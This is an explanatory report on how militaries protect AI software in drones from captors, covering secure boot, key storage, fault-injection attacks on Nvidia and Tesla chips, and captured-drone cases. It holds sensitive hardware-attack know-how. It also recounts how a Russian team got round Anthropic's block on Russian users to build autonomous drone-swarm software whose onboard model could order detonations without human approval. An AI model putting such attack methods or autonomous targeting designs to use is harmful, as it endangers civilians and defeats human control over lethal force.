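# Protecting Military Drone AI from Capture and Copying: Tamper Resistance, Locked Functions and End-User Vetting

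## What an adversary gains from a captured drone

Armed forces lose large numbers of reconnaissance and attack drones over enemy-held ground. Many of these drones now carry AI software that navigates by camera when satellite signals are jammed, recognises vehicles and buildings, or steers the final seconds of an attack. A captor who tries to read, reuse or copy one therefore has its computer to work with as well as its airframe. Engineers use anti-tamper measures to try to prevent, delay or detect attempts to read or alter captured equipment. Governments and manufacturers also act before any loss, by switching off functions in the drones they export and vetting buyers.

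Cheap drones have made capture routine. American Predators and Reapers cost tens of millions of dollars each, but Ukraine began buying off-the-shelf aircraft for a few hundred, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, puts the first version of the Molniya, a Russian attack drone made of foam and plywood, at about $300, and cites a count of some 2,200 launches of its successor, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone. Planners call such drones attritable, meaning cheap enough to plan for their loss, and a force that flies them must also expect some to be captured. If only one in a hundred of those Molniya-2s had come down unexploded, Ukrainian examiners would have had 22 to study.

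### What the electronics hold

An AI-equipped drone captured intact usually contains two computers. The flight controller keeps it in the air. According to Wilson and Donnelly's *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, it compares the aircraft's position with its intended position to calculate a velocity, then converts that velocity into motor thrust, correcting for wind. The onboard computer, a separate and far more powerful board that often has a graphics chip, runs the AI. Makers can add it to an existing design. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that the Shahed MS001, an upgraded long-range attack drone in Russian service, keeps the standard model's flight controller and adds an Nvidia Jetson. The Jetson is a small commercial computer that Nvidia sells to students and developers, with variants from $249, according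 to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Both computers run firmware, the low-level software in a device's own memory that starts it up and operates its hardware. A flight controller holds little besides its firmware and settings. The onboard computer also has a full operating system and a storage drive, which holds most of what a captor might want: the program code, the weights and the mission data.

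A model that recognises targets applies a long chain of multiplications and additions to the pixels of an image. The model's structure fixes the order of these operations, and the weights are the numbers used in them, often millions. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives the right answer on a large set of example images. The program code feeds camera frames to the model and turns its results, such as "vehicle, lower left", into steering commands.

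Mission data is whatever the crew loaded for a flight or the drone recorded during it, such as a route, target coordinates, video or photographs of the terrain. The V2U, a Russian attack drone, presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. An adversary may also gain the drone's radio and its cryptographic keys. The V2U has a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and a SIM card contains a secret number that the network uses to recognise a subscriber. Military radios hold comparable secrets.

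### Keys, encryption and root access

Encryption scrambles data using a secret number called a key. Anyone with the key can reverse the scrambling, but to anyone else the data look like noise. *Anti-Tamper Technology* (Cain, 2013), a master's thesis on the American anti-tamper programme, describes an old example, the German Enigma machine of the Second World War. The operator set its rotors and notched wheels to a prescribed sequence before typing, and the receiver needed the same sequence to read the message. German intelligence sent out new code books every month. An enemy who had a machine but no code book understood the method but could not simply read the messages, so Allied codebreakers had to find patterns in them.

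Unlike an Enigma machine, a drone has no operator on board to enter a secret, yet its computer has to decrypt the software before running it. The key therefore either sits permanently in a chip in the drone (a device key) or is loaded before take-off and stays in memory during the flight. With a device key, a captor who has the whole drone has both the encrypted files and the key that decrypts them. Much anti-tamper engineering aims to make that key hard to extract.

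Encrypting a drone's drive protects the data while the computer is off. Once the computer has started and unlocked the drive, a captor with root access can usually read the decrypted files, unless special hardware keeps some of them separate. Root access means full control of the operating system, including permission to read any file and replace any program.

### Four reasons to open one

Captors want different things, and the parts they need differ accordingly.

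| Aim | What the captor needs from the drone | What the captor can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Fly the drone again | Airframe, motors, and a flight controller and radio that it can reset or replace | Weights, program code, mission data |
| Run the software on other drones | Weights, model structure, program code | The airframe, the radio keys, any understanding of the model |
| Study the software in order to jam or deceive it | A copy of the model that it can test, or code it can read; details of the radio and navigation | A drone that still flies |
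| Read the mission data | The storage drive, and the key if there is encryption | Weights, a working drone |

Flying a captured drone again depends mostly on its hardware. A captor that wants only the aircraft can discard the onboard computer, so encrypting the weights does nothing to stop it. Locked firmware forces the captor to replace boards, which may not be worth the trouble on a $300 drone. A captor can also get the hardware without the software. Russian forces reportedly took apart an American-made Hornet attack drone without getting the software that makes it effective, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*.

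The weights matter most to a captor who wants to reuse the AI on other drones, and people often overestimate how hard this is. A captor can run stolen weights without understanding them. They can copy the weights, the model's structure and the surrounding code onto the same kind of board and get the same outputs the owner did. If the board is a commercial one, the captor can buy more. The American telecommunications agency NTIA notes that users can run openly published models on their own machines, which limits anyone's ability to monitor the use. The same is true of a stolen model. The code expects a particular camera and flight controller, so it may need adapting, but this is ordinary engineering work.

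Capturing a drone does not give an adversary the owner's ability to build the next version. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* distinguishes an AI company's weights, which can be isolated as a single digital artifact, from its know-how, which is spread over source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. A drone contains some of the owner's weights but none of this know-how. Lacking the know-how matters less than it might seem, because a competent team can continue training stolen weights on its own images.

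Studying the software takes more skill, but a captor can start with very little. Wilson and Donnelly describe adversarial patches, printed patterns that make a recognition model miss a tank or mistake it for something harmless. A captor with a running copy of the model can test such patterns, or plain camouflage, on a bench for as long as it likes. Even knowing which objects the model looks for helps. Tom's Hardware reports that defenders in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where Russian drones have attacked petrol stations, have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Ukrainian investigators had read the list of target types in recovered drones, but it is unclear whether the list prompted the sheeting. The city's acting mayor counted 54 drone hits on petrol stations in 24 days, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI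 Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), and those attacks alone would have been reason enough for the precaution.

Mission data is often the most urgent gain from a captured drone, because a flight log may lead back to the launch site. Using it requires no AI expertise. Mail.ru's *Установлено место сборки дронов, которыми хотели атаковать аэродром под Ростовом*, a Russian news item, covers drones that the security services had seized before an attack. It reports that staff of a closed research institute recovered a flight plan from a memory module and inferred the village where Ukrainians assembled the aircraft. The item offers no independent confirmation of this claim, but the method is plausible.

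### Why autonomy raises the stakes

The operator of a remotely piloted drone makes its decisions. Bondar describes how this works for the Lancet, a Russian munition that circles before it strikes. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew chooses a target, and the station sends the target's coordinates and picture to the munition. Someone who captures and opens that Lancet finds only the details of that target.

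The Molniya's basic homing system is somewhat more advanced. After the operator locks onto a target, the software follows the high-contrast moving object in the image and keeps steering if the radio link fails. Because the software does not classify the object, a captor who copied it would gain a useful jamming-resistant tracker but learn nothing about which targets the other side is looking for.

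A fully autonomous drone has to carry its entire model, because it may have no link to a server at headquarters. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains that the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had no antenna for an operator's signals. Its Jetson computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images and examine the code that showed what the drone had learned to attack. Investigators had been finding Jetsons in Russian weapons for over a year, but DroneXL notes that a chip proves only that the hardware was there, while readable code is evidence of what the hardware was doing. A captor who wanted to copy the model would start from the same files.

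An autonomous drone without a radio carries no radio keys, and a captor learns nothing from it about the owner's communications.

### Who the captor is

A front-line unit has hours or days, a repair bench and a laptop. It wants to get the captured drone flying again, or to find the launch point of a drone that has just hit it, and it can read any data the maker left unprotected. Commercial tools let it recover a little more. In an undated press release, MSAB claims that *XRY Drone*, its forensic product for police and military users, can recover flight paths, images and origin from popular civilian models. A vendor's claim about consumer drones is weak evidence about military ones, but makers build many attritable drones from consumer parts.

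A state laboratory has months or years, specialists in chips and machine learning, and a supply of drones captured at the front. The closest thing to a public assessment of such an opponent is a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND on the theft of model weights. The report concerns the large models of AI companies, so its scores do not carry over to captured drones, but two of its observations do. First, people often estimate the cost of an attack from what it takes to develop it, but a state that already has the tools and staff pays only the much lower marginal cost of using them again. Second, the experts RAND consulted agreed far more about what weak attackers can do than about what strong ones can do. Any confident claim that a protection will defeat a state laboratory therefore deserves suspicion.

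The capabilities of an armed group with outside help are harder to judge. On its own, the group has roughly the means of a front-line unit, with more time. A sponsor can add to these means by taking the drone into its own laboratory or by sending back a finished method. A method that took the laboratory a year to develop might reach the group as a file and a page of instructions. So if a state shares its method, a much weaker captor may be able to defeat a protection that only a state could defeat the first time. Most such groups would gain little from studying enemy software, but they would gain more from working target recognition that they could load onto their own drones.

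### How to judge a protection

Nobody who designs these measures claims they are absolute. The American programme, as Cain quotes it, aims to make exploitation so slow, expensive and difficult that by the time it succeeds the owner will have replaced the technology with "the next generation version". The thesis also repeats the programme's working assumption that a system lost in combat is compromised. It makes sense to compare protections by how much time, how much money and how many captured drones a particular captor would need to defeat them.

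How long a drone's secrets need protecting depends on the captor's aim. The location of a launch site may be worthless within days. If the captor wants to deceive the owner's other drones, fast retraining helps the owner. *Developing drone technology for future warfare*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes a system that lets soldiers adapt a drone's vision models to new targets within 24 hours. A disguise that a captor worked out against last month's model may fail against this month's, but it may also still work, because training on new targets does not necessarily remove old blind spots. Delay helps least against reuse, because a stolen model keeps recognising tanks for as long as tanks look the way they do, even if the owner upgrades its own. The American rationale therefore suits good target recognisers less well than secrets that quickly lose their value.

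The number of captured drones matters because some hardware attacks ruin the device, and because more attempts raise the overall chance of success. RAND gives the same warning about its own scores, which rate a single operation. If each captured drone gives a captor an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n drones is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A 5 per cent chance per drone therefore becomes about 64 per cent over twenty drones, which is not many for an attritable type. Giving every drone its own device key limits the loss of mission data and radio secrets, since opening one aircraft does not open the next. It protects the weights much less, because every drone of a type normally carries the same model and a captor needs to extract it only once.

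## What captors have copied, and what they can get without a capture

The public record of captured drones includes several copied airframes, one well-documented case in which investigators read a drone's targeting code, and many unproven claims.

### The RQ-170 and the aircraft that followed

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth reconnaissance drone, and showed it on television nearly intact. Iran said its electronic warfare specialists had taken control of the aircraft in flight, while American officials blamed a malfunction. President Obama publicly asked for it back, but Iran kept it. Iran later claimed to have reverse-engineered the drone and unveiled its own models that, according to Military Times, appeared to draw heavily on the design.

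The best-supported claim about Iran's copying of the RQ-170 is that it copied the drone's shape. In February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone in Israeli airspace, and Israeli officials described it as a copy of the RQ-170. Their description is better evidence than an Iranian exhibition, because Israel had the wreckage and no reason to exaggerate the skill of Iranian engineers.

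There is much less evidence on software. In 2013 Iranian television broadcast aerial video that it said came from the captured drone's memory. If so, Iran recovered mission data, but that does not show it recovered the programs that flew the aircraft. A tailless aircraft like this one needs a computer to stay stable, so the Iranian copies must have flight-control software, but Iranian engineers could have written it themselves. The RQ-170 predates the neural networks that now recognise objects in images, so it probably carried no target-recognition model to copy.

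### LUCAS, an American copy of an Iranian drone

The United States has also copied an Iranian drone. LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, is an American one-way attack drone modelled on the Shahed-136, the triangular, propeller-driven drone that Iran builds and Russia uses against Ukraine. The United States copied the airframe and the idea that a slow, simple aircraft can carry a useful warhead a long way at low cost. A standard Shahed-136 flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch. It has no AI worth stealing, and there is little reason to think any Iranian software went into LUCAS.

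Russia got the same airframe from Iran by agreement. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that the Russian version, called Geran, still looks like the Iranian drones of 2022 from the outside, but successive modifications have made it markedly different inside, even from the first Russian-built examples of 2023. A captor who copies the airframe therefore gets a design that stays useful for years, while the electronics in the same wreck may be out of date within months.

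### The Dive-LD

On 8 September 2026 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps published video and photographs of an American underwater drone, which it said it had caught that day in the Strait of Hormuz. The vehicle was a Dive-LD, a 5.8-metre submersible that the American company Anduril builds for surveying the seabed, hunting mines and gathering intelligence. Naval News' *Underwater Drone Captured By Iran Matches American Anduril Model* compared the Iranian photograph with reference images and found matches down to the flood holes and fastenings. The next day Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, confirmed the loss, according to Binnie's *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*. He called the vehicle a "mass-produced attritable submarine" and said its designers had expected some to be captured.

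The two sides disagree about how Iran got the Dive-LD. The Guards said in a statement carried by The Jerusalem Post that they had "trapped" one of the most modern submarines in the American military. Captain Tim Hawkins of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said it had malfunctioned and drifted for more than a day before the Guards picked it up. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*, quotes him as saying that it was an older model, had collected no sensitive data and carried no classified sonar or radar.

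Hawkins had an interest in playing down the loss, and his account leaves some room for doubt. He also said the drone was surveying regional waters when it failed, so it had presumably recorded something, even if the Navy does not count it as sensitive. Luckey said it had worked in the region for months and provided "significant value". Iran had an interest in playing up the loss. *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, suggested that the capture could expose advanced technology, navigation data and seabed intelligence, but that does not show that anyone has extracted any of this.

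The most useful independent assessment comes from Bryan Clark, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He told Military Times that Iranian engineers "could definitely reverse-engineer the mechanical systems", but that the software has built-in defences. The first claim is easy to believe given what happened after 2011, but copying the mechanical systems may gain Iran little, because the Dive-LD consists mostly of off-the-shelf and 3D-printed parts, according to Sandboxx (2026), an American military news site. The second claim is harder to assess because the article does not describe the defences. Sandboxx says Iran might learn something about Lattice, Anduril's command-and-control software, but adds that Lattice runs largely off the vehicle. Keeping software ashore protects it from a captor better than any onboard encryption can, but a submersible on a ten-day mission,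 mostly out of radio contact, has to carry enough software to do its job alone.

Iran's embassy in Ghana joked that the drone was "fully intact" and "still blinking". The post was meant to mock and is weak evidence. But if the lights really were on, the vehicle still had power, and a running computer may already have unlocked its encrypted storage.

On 22 September, two weeks after the Dive-LD was captured, a Guards spokesman said that Iran would begin reverse-engineering it, according to Press TV's *Iran to begin reverse-engineering captured US underwater drone* (2026). Five days later the Guards claimed to have captured a second American underwater drone, a REMUS 600, according to Press TV's *IRGC captures second US underwater drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

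A captor can copy a drone's data before giving the drone back. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater glider, a slow survey drone, in the South China Sea. The Pentagon demanded its return and China agreed within two days, the Los Angeles Times (2016) reported. The glider collected data such as water salinity and was not among the Navy's most sophisticated, so little may have been at stake. But copying an unprotected drive takes hours, and a returned drone would not necessarily show any sign of it.

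### Software read from drones in Ukraine

The strongest public case of someone reading autonomy software from an enemy drone is still the unencrypted Jetson module from the Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the object-recognition code was readable in the wreckage of the drone, a Molniya. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreck. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reproduces a photograph of the module.

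This drone exploded near a petrol station, but its computer survived well enough for investigators to read it. An owner therefore cannot count on the warhead to destroy the software, even when the attack goes as planned.

Copying the drone's abilities takes more than reading its code. No public report shows that Ukraine ran the recovered model on one of its own drones, and it may have had no reason to, since Ukrainian companies make similar systems.

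Russia had reportedly failed to get the Hornet attack drone's software, but it now claims success. Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer at a Russian drone developer, told the state news agency TASS that his engineers had opened the drone's "brains", according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru. He said they put the Hornet's computer into a "cybernetic sleep", in which it flew missions and found and destroyed targets, until they understood how it worked. He said they also reached the protocols and data libraries that Ukrainian forces used.

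This sounds like an ordinary engineering method. Developers often connect a drone's real computer to a simulator that feeds it artificial camera images and sensor readings, then record the commands it sends. A captor could do the same without reading the model's weights, provided the computer still starts and accepts the simulator's input. The claim is therefore plausible, but it comes from an interested party through state media, without independent confirmation, and "protocols and data libraries" could mean many things. The Hornet is not a confirmed case of extraction.

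Beyond the Zaporizhzhia drone, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a captor extracting autonomy software from a military drone, and none of a captor reusing it. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has done it. A state that can run an enemy's target-recognition model has good reason to keep this secret, because an owner who found out would retrain the model or change the code. The owner may never find out, since copying leaves no trace on the drones still in service. The Allies read Enigma messages in the Second World War and kept this secret for about three decades.

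The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has secretly extracted such a model. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of an extraction at 50 per cent and guesses that the public would hear about one extraction in ten. After hearing nothing, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 47 per cent. The cases that do become public are the ones somebody wanted to publicise. Iran gains prestige from a captured submarine, and Ukraine had good reason to show the world what had killed three people at a petrol station.

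### Computers, models and footage for sale or for free

Captors can also get much of what is inside a drone without capturing one. The computer is the easiest part to get. The Jetson boards in the Molniya and the upgraded Shahed are commercial products, and Russia obtains them despite export controls. Restricted parts can also arrive quickly. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) describes a jet-powered Geran-4, shot down by Ukraine in mid-August 2026, that contained nearly 100 foreign components. Twelve had readable production dates, and seven of those were from 2026, including a microcontroller made in early February, about six months before the drone was shot down. These parts are simpler than a Jetson, but they show that a captor with Russia's purchasing networks does not need to salvage hardware from the battlefield.

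Target recognition takes more work, though less than it once did. Researchers and companies have published the weights of object-detection models, programs that draw a box around each object in an image and name it. Many already recognise people, cars and lorries, because those categories are common in the photographs used to train them. A developer can continue training one of these models on aerial images of particular vehicles, which takes far less data and computing than starting from nothing. The resulting model can run on a small onboard computer. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes a Ukrainian drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres, says that its AI uses simple image-recognition tools and is very different from the kind that runs in data centres.

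Drone footage is also plentiful. *Russian team 'misused' Claude AI to train a killer drone* (Heckman, 2026), a CNA commentary, reports that Ukraine's own drone video system, OCHI, has gathered over 2 million hours of footage since 2022. OCHI is a Ukrainian military asset, and nothing suggests that Russia has access to it. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Enabled Intelligence, an American company, has packaged that amount of Ukrainian footage for training military AI. Anyone can collect the much smaller share that soldiers, journalists and volunteers post online. To train a model on these clips, somebody has to label what each frame shows, and the clips are skewed toward successful attacks because people tend to post those.

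### DronDoc, a drone swarm built without a capture

A small Russian team used these ingredients to develop software for a swarm of small attack drones. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the American company Anthropic on abuse of its own products, describes the project, which the developers called "DronDoc" or "Serafim". From mid-May 2026 they used Claude Code, a programming tool built on Anthropic's AI model Claude, to write and test the software. They got round the company's block on Russian users by routing their traffic through commercial servers.

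The team scraped Ukrainian combat footage from the internet and used it to train a classifier, a model that sorts images into categories. It divided targets into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian systems on a list of things not to attack. Anthropic does not say where online the footage came from. Heckman suggests several possible sources, including Telegram channels and the archives of researchers who document the war, but says nobody knows which is right.

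Besides recognition, the planned software included a shared memory for the swarm, logic to keep the drones coordinated when some failed, and a small onboard language model to choose between attacking, observing and returning. One component would steer the drone to its target by camera and issue the command to detonate. Others would listen for sounds and locate enemy drone pilots from their radio links. The onboard model could select targets, including from a category called "person", and order a detonation without human approval.

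The team trained its models on a rented graphics computer, tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic describes no flights or use at the front. Software that selects targets in a simulator can fail on a vibrating airframe with a cheap camera in bad light, so the list of abilities is best read as a partly built design.

Anthropic is also uncertain about who these people were. It assesses that they were a small freelance team, not a Russian state entity, and that they did both civilian and military work. It linked nine accounts to the group, eight of which were used only for ordinary freelance jobs. The company believes the team had ties to a regional university with a research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. The developers claimed funding from Russia's defence ministry and two state-backed technology programmes, which Anthropic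 says it cannot verify. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account either, and the company sees only the work that passed through its own service. Still, a report that its product helped to write weapons software is unflattering to the company, which makes the basic facts more credible.

If the assessment is right, freelancers with subscriptions and public video took a few months to build a rough version of what a captor might hope to find in a drone, and encrypting every drone at the front would not have slowed them down.

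### Stealing from the manufacturer

Anthropic's report also describes a theft away from the battlefield. A Russian-speaking hacking group broke into the email of at least two drone component makers and stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system, the code and tools that a manufacturer gives to customers who build on its product. The hackers studied the kit for several days and recovered the system's architecture, parts list and suppliers, along with details of an unannounced product. The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine* (2026) reports that Anthropic's attribution matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the United States and Britain link to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

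For a captor who wants to build its own version, the manufacturer's files may be more useful than a captured drone. A wreck shows a design already in use, while the files can also reveal who supplies the manufacturer and what it plans to build next. The thief does not have to defeat any protection on the drone to get them.

### What capture still adds

| Source | What it provides | What is missing |
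|---|---|---|
| Commercial computers | The same hardware the enemy uses | All the software |
| Open detection models | General recognition of people and vehicles | Military types, and any connection to a drone's controls |
| Public combat footage | Real targets in real conditions | Labels, and most of the failures |
| Files stolen from a manufacturer | Design, suppliers, future products | Possibly the settings and mission data of the drones in the field |
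| A captured drone | The software as the enemy flies it | Training data, design documents, the reasons behind choices |

Unlike the other sources, a captured drone provides parts that already work together. Its AI model is built for images from that particular camera, runs fast enough on that board and sends commands that the flight controller can follow. Much of the effort in a project like DronDoc goes into joining these pieces. A captor can skip most of that work by copying the whole arrangement, down to the same model of camera.

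A captured drone also contains many small settings that its developers found by trial and error. One sets how high the model's confidence score must be before the drone commits to a target, and another sets what the drone does when smoke hides the target for half a second. The Fourth Law tests its drones every day, NPR reports, and the result of months of such testing may be a page of numbers in a file. A competitor could find similar numbers, but only by flying and losing drones of its own. Copying them saves that work, which matters most to groups with few engineers and least to a state that already makes comparable drones.

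A captor would struggle most to learn the model's weaknesses from other sources. Public footage does not show which camouflage prevents the enemy's model from detecting a target. An open model might help a little if the enemy started from the same one, because models with a common origin often share some mistakes, but the captor would be guessing. With the captured software, the captor can test for weaknesses directly.

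Even then, captors need time to use what they learn. The Kyiv Independent visited a Ukrainian defence ministry institution where specialists dismantle Russian weapons, trace each component to its maker and work out what it does. They estimate that Ukraine needs four to six months to develop a working countermeasure, while Russian engineers can modify the drone again within two or three, so a drone may change one to three times before the countermeasure to its first version is ready. Captors therefore need a steady supply of recent wrecks, which attritable drones provide.

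## Encrypting the stored software and checking it at start-up

Ukrainian specialists could read the targeting code of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia because its maker had left the computer's storage unencrypted. The drone's Jetson board can decrypt its own software as it starts and block software that the owner has not approved, but the maker has to set this up before delivery. Once this is set up, a captor cannot simply copy the files and has to attack the chip.

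### From power-on to a running model

Nvidia's developer guide for two recent Jetson generations, Orin and Thor, describes a typical protected start. When the power comes on, the processor runs a small program called the boot ROM. Every later check depends on this program. The chip factory builds it into the silicon, so neither the drone's owner nor a captor can replace it. The same chip contains fuses, tiny links that a manufacturer burns to record a number. According to Nvidia's *Secure Boot*, a fuse bit set to 1 can never go back to 0.

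The boot ROM fetches the next program, the bootloader, from ordinary storage and checks its signature. To make that signature, the owner computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the program changes, and then transforms the hash with a private key that never leaves the owner's premises. The matching public key can be used to verify the signature but not to make a new one. The fuses record a hash of the public key, so a captor cannot substitute its own key. If the captor alters the bootloader, its hash no longer matches the signed one and the computer will not run it.

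The bootloader checks the operating system in a similar way. On a Jetson, this check uses a separate set of keys under UEFI, the start-up standard of ordinary PCs, because the fuse-based protection ends at the bootloader. If the owner enables only the fuse-based protection, the verified bootloader may still start an operating system that the owner never approved.

Start-up checks keep a captor from booting a modified system that would copy out the model, but they don't encrypt the stored data. The captor can still remove the storage chip, read it with other equipment and run the signed weights elsewhere.

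Encryption closes that route. On a Jetson, the owner can burn a secret key into the fuses, which the chip uses to decrypt the bootloader, and other keys cover the later stages. On the older Xavier generation, NVIDIA puts a further key in an encrypted store, and the chip's cryptographic unit retrieves it to decrypt the operating system's core files. Program code and weights normally sit on the main disk, which has its own encryption. In *Security Advisory* (September 2026), Quentin Kaiser, a researcher at the European security company ONEKEY, explains that the computer encrypts this disk the first time it starts, using a passphrase from a program in the protected enclave. It requests the same passphrase at every later start, and even the person who installed the software doesn't know it.

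An old program with a known flaw still carries a valid signature, so a captor might install it on purpose. Thor accepts up to 16 signing keys, and the owner can revoke 15 of them. If the owner signs the corrected program with a new key and revokes the old one, drones that have received the change will no longer start the flawed version.

Nvidia's guide warns that burning interdependent fuses in the wrong order can leave a board inoperable, and the owner has to guard the private key for as long as the drones need updates. A workshop assembling cheap attack drones in a hurry may decide that this is too much trouble. But the maker of the Zaporizhzhia drone needed no permission from Nvidia to encrypt its software, since buyers generate their own keys and burn their own fuses.

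### A drone has to unlock itself

A phone mixes its owner's PIN into the key that protects its data, so a thief needs both the phone and the PIN. A drone that starts unattended has no one to enter a PIN, so its security depends on the chip keeping the key secret.

Reading the secrets out of a drone's chip weakens signatures less than encryption, because checking a signature requires no secret. A captor who read every fuse in the chip could immediately decrypt that drone's software, and the software of every other drone with the same secret burned in, but still could not sign software that the rest of the fleet would accept.

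A captor often does not need to read the key, because an undamaged drone decrypts its software as soon as it gets power. The captor still has to divert the start-up or break into the running system. Encryption therefore works fairly well against a front-line unit with a laptop and a card reader, but a laboratory will attack the chip itself.

Owners can choose where the key comes from, and fuses are the most common choice. They are cheap and give the same result in heat and cold. But somebody has to generate the secret and write it into the chip, so a copy may exist at the factory, where a thief could take it without touching a drone. Fuses also hold the secret when the power is off, so a laboratory that can open a chip and inspect its structures can look for it there.

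A physical unclonable function, or PUF, derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips instead of storing it. When a memory chip powers on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before anything is written to it, depending on slight mismatches between its transistors. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip but is mostly the same each time a given chip powers on.

Even occasional changes in the cells' values matter, because a key with one wrong bit decrypts nothing. Suppose a chip needs a 256-bit key and each cell departs from its usual value in 5 per cent of starts. With one cell per bit, about 13 bits would be wrong on average. With fifteen cells per bit and a majority vote, each bit has about a 2 in 10 million chance of being wrong, and the whole key fails about once in 20,000 starts. Real designs use methods that need fewer cells, but they all keep some correction data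 in ordinary storage, which should be useless without the chip it belongs to.

With a PUF, the key does not exist while the chip is off, so a captor cannot find it with a microscope. But the chip regenerates the key for whoever switches it on, so a PUF adds no protection against a captor who can interfere with the start-up.

Of these options, only loading a key before each flight deals with the unattended start. The crew sends the key from a ground unit, and the drone keeps it in memory that is erased when power is lost, so a captor who finds the drone with a dead battery has the encrypted files but no key. However, if a voltage dip restarts the onboard computer in flight, the computer cannot unlock itself again. A drone that comes down with its battery connected still has its key. The ground unit also becomes a target, and crews who launch dozens of drones a day have another step they could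 forget.

| Source of the key | Drone found without power | Drone found still running | Burden on the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | Key is in the chip | Chip has already used the key | Writing keys at the factory and guarding any copies |
| Manufacturing variation (PUF) | No key until the chip starts, then the same key every time | Chip has already used the key | Registering each chip and storing correction data |
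| Loaded before flight | No key | Key is in memory until the power fails | A step for the crew, and no restart in flight |

The drone can also compute its key from two random numbers of equal length, A stored in the chip and B loaded by the crew. The key is A XOR B, which means flipping each bit of A where B has a 1. Neither number alone reveals anything about the key, so a captor who breaks the chip still needs B. To avoid rewriting the whole model for every flight, the drone can keep the weights encrypted under one fixed key and store that key encrypted under the flight's own key, so that only a few bytes change. However, a captor who extracts the fixed key from one drone can decrypt the same model file from all the others.

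### Skipping a check on the Tegra X2

The start-up check is itself software, and it contains an instruction that stops the start-up if the signature is wrong. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs the chip, for instance with a very short drop in its supply voltage, so that it miscalculates or skips an instruction at that moment. If the chip skips the instruction that stops the start-up, the computer carries on as though the signature were correct.

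The best-documented attack on hardware like that in drones comes from a 2021 study at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin), *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues attacked the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2016. The chip is used in the Jetson TX2 board, and versions of it went into Tesla's driver assistance and the entertainment systems of Mercedes cars. The researchers had full physical access to a board, could solder on it, and used what they call "cheap and readily available equipment".

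The team got in through a hidden loader that Nvidia uses to test X2 chips during manufacturing. Fuses disable the loader in the chips Nvidia sells, but it accepts unsigned code, so a fault during the fuse check was enough to give the team the highest level of control over the chip. They read out the protected start-up program and the keys stored with it, then used these to decrypt Nvidia's next program in the chain. They write that an attacker could go on to decrypt the later software that a product's maker had encrypted.

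They first succeeded after roughly eight hours of automated attempts, and could then repeat the attack in less than ten seconds, usually in less than two. A state with many identical drones would need to do the eight-hour search only once. The team adds that a small circuit soldered to the board could repeat the fault at every start, as a commercial add-on for the Nintendo Switch games console already did.

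Bittner and colleagues worked on a development kit rather than a sealed product. They also had the source code of the start-up program for the chip's predecessor, which somebody had put on the internet, and they say it massively increased their understanding of the X2. A captor without that code would have needed longer, but a state may have better sources than a public code repository.

Nvidia repeated the experiments, confirmed that the X2 and earlier chips were vulnerable, and told the researchers that all newer Tegra chips contain countermeasures. For products already in use, it suggested making the board harder to work on, for example with heat-resistant resin and permanent metal shielding. These measures slow a captor down and suit drones because they need no new chip. The researchers point out that an attacker interested in only one device could get around them by moving the chip to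 a custom board.

A detector inside the chip can shut it down when the supply voltage is disturbed. The chip can also use redundancy, such as checking the same condition twice, so that skipping one instruction does not bypass the check. The study recommends using both, because some faults will get past either one alone. It found most of the redundancy measures in the leaked code for a revised version of the X1, but the X2 does not use them.

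### Tesla's driving models

A car's driver-assistance system resembles an autonomous drone more closely than a games console does, because its software turns camera images into steering and its maker wants to keep the weights secret. In December 2023 three other TU Berlin researchers, Christian Werling, Niclas Kühnapfel and Hans Niklas Jacob, presented a fault-injection attack on Tesla's Autopilot computer at the yearly congress of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), a German hackers' association. According to their summary, CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), they gained root access and could extract arbitrary code and user data. They also obtained a key unique to that computer, which it uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. A captor who extracted such a key from a drone that reports to a headquarters might be able to pose as the drone.

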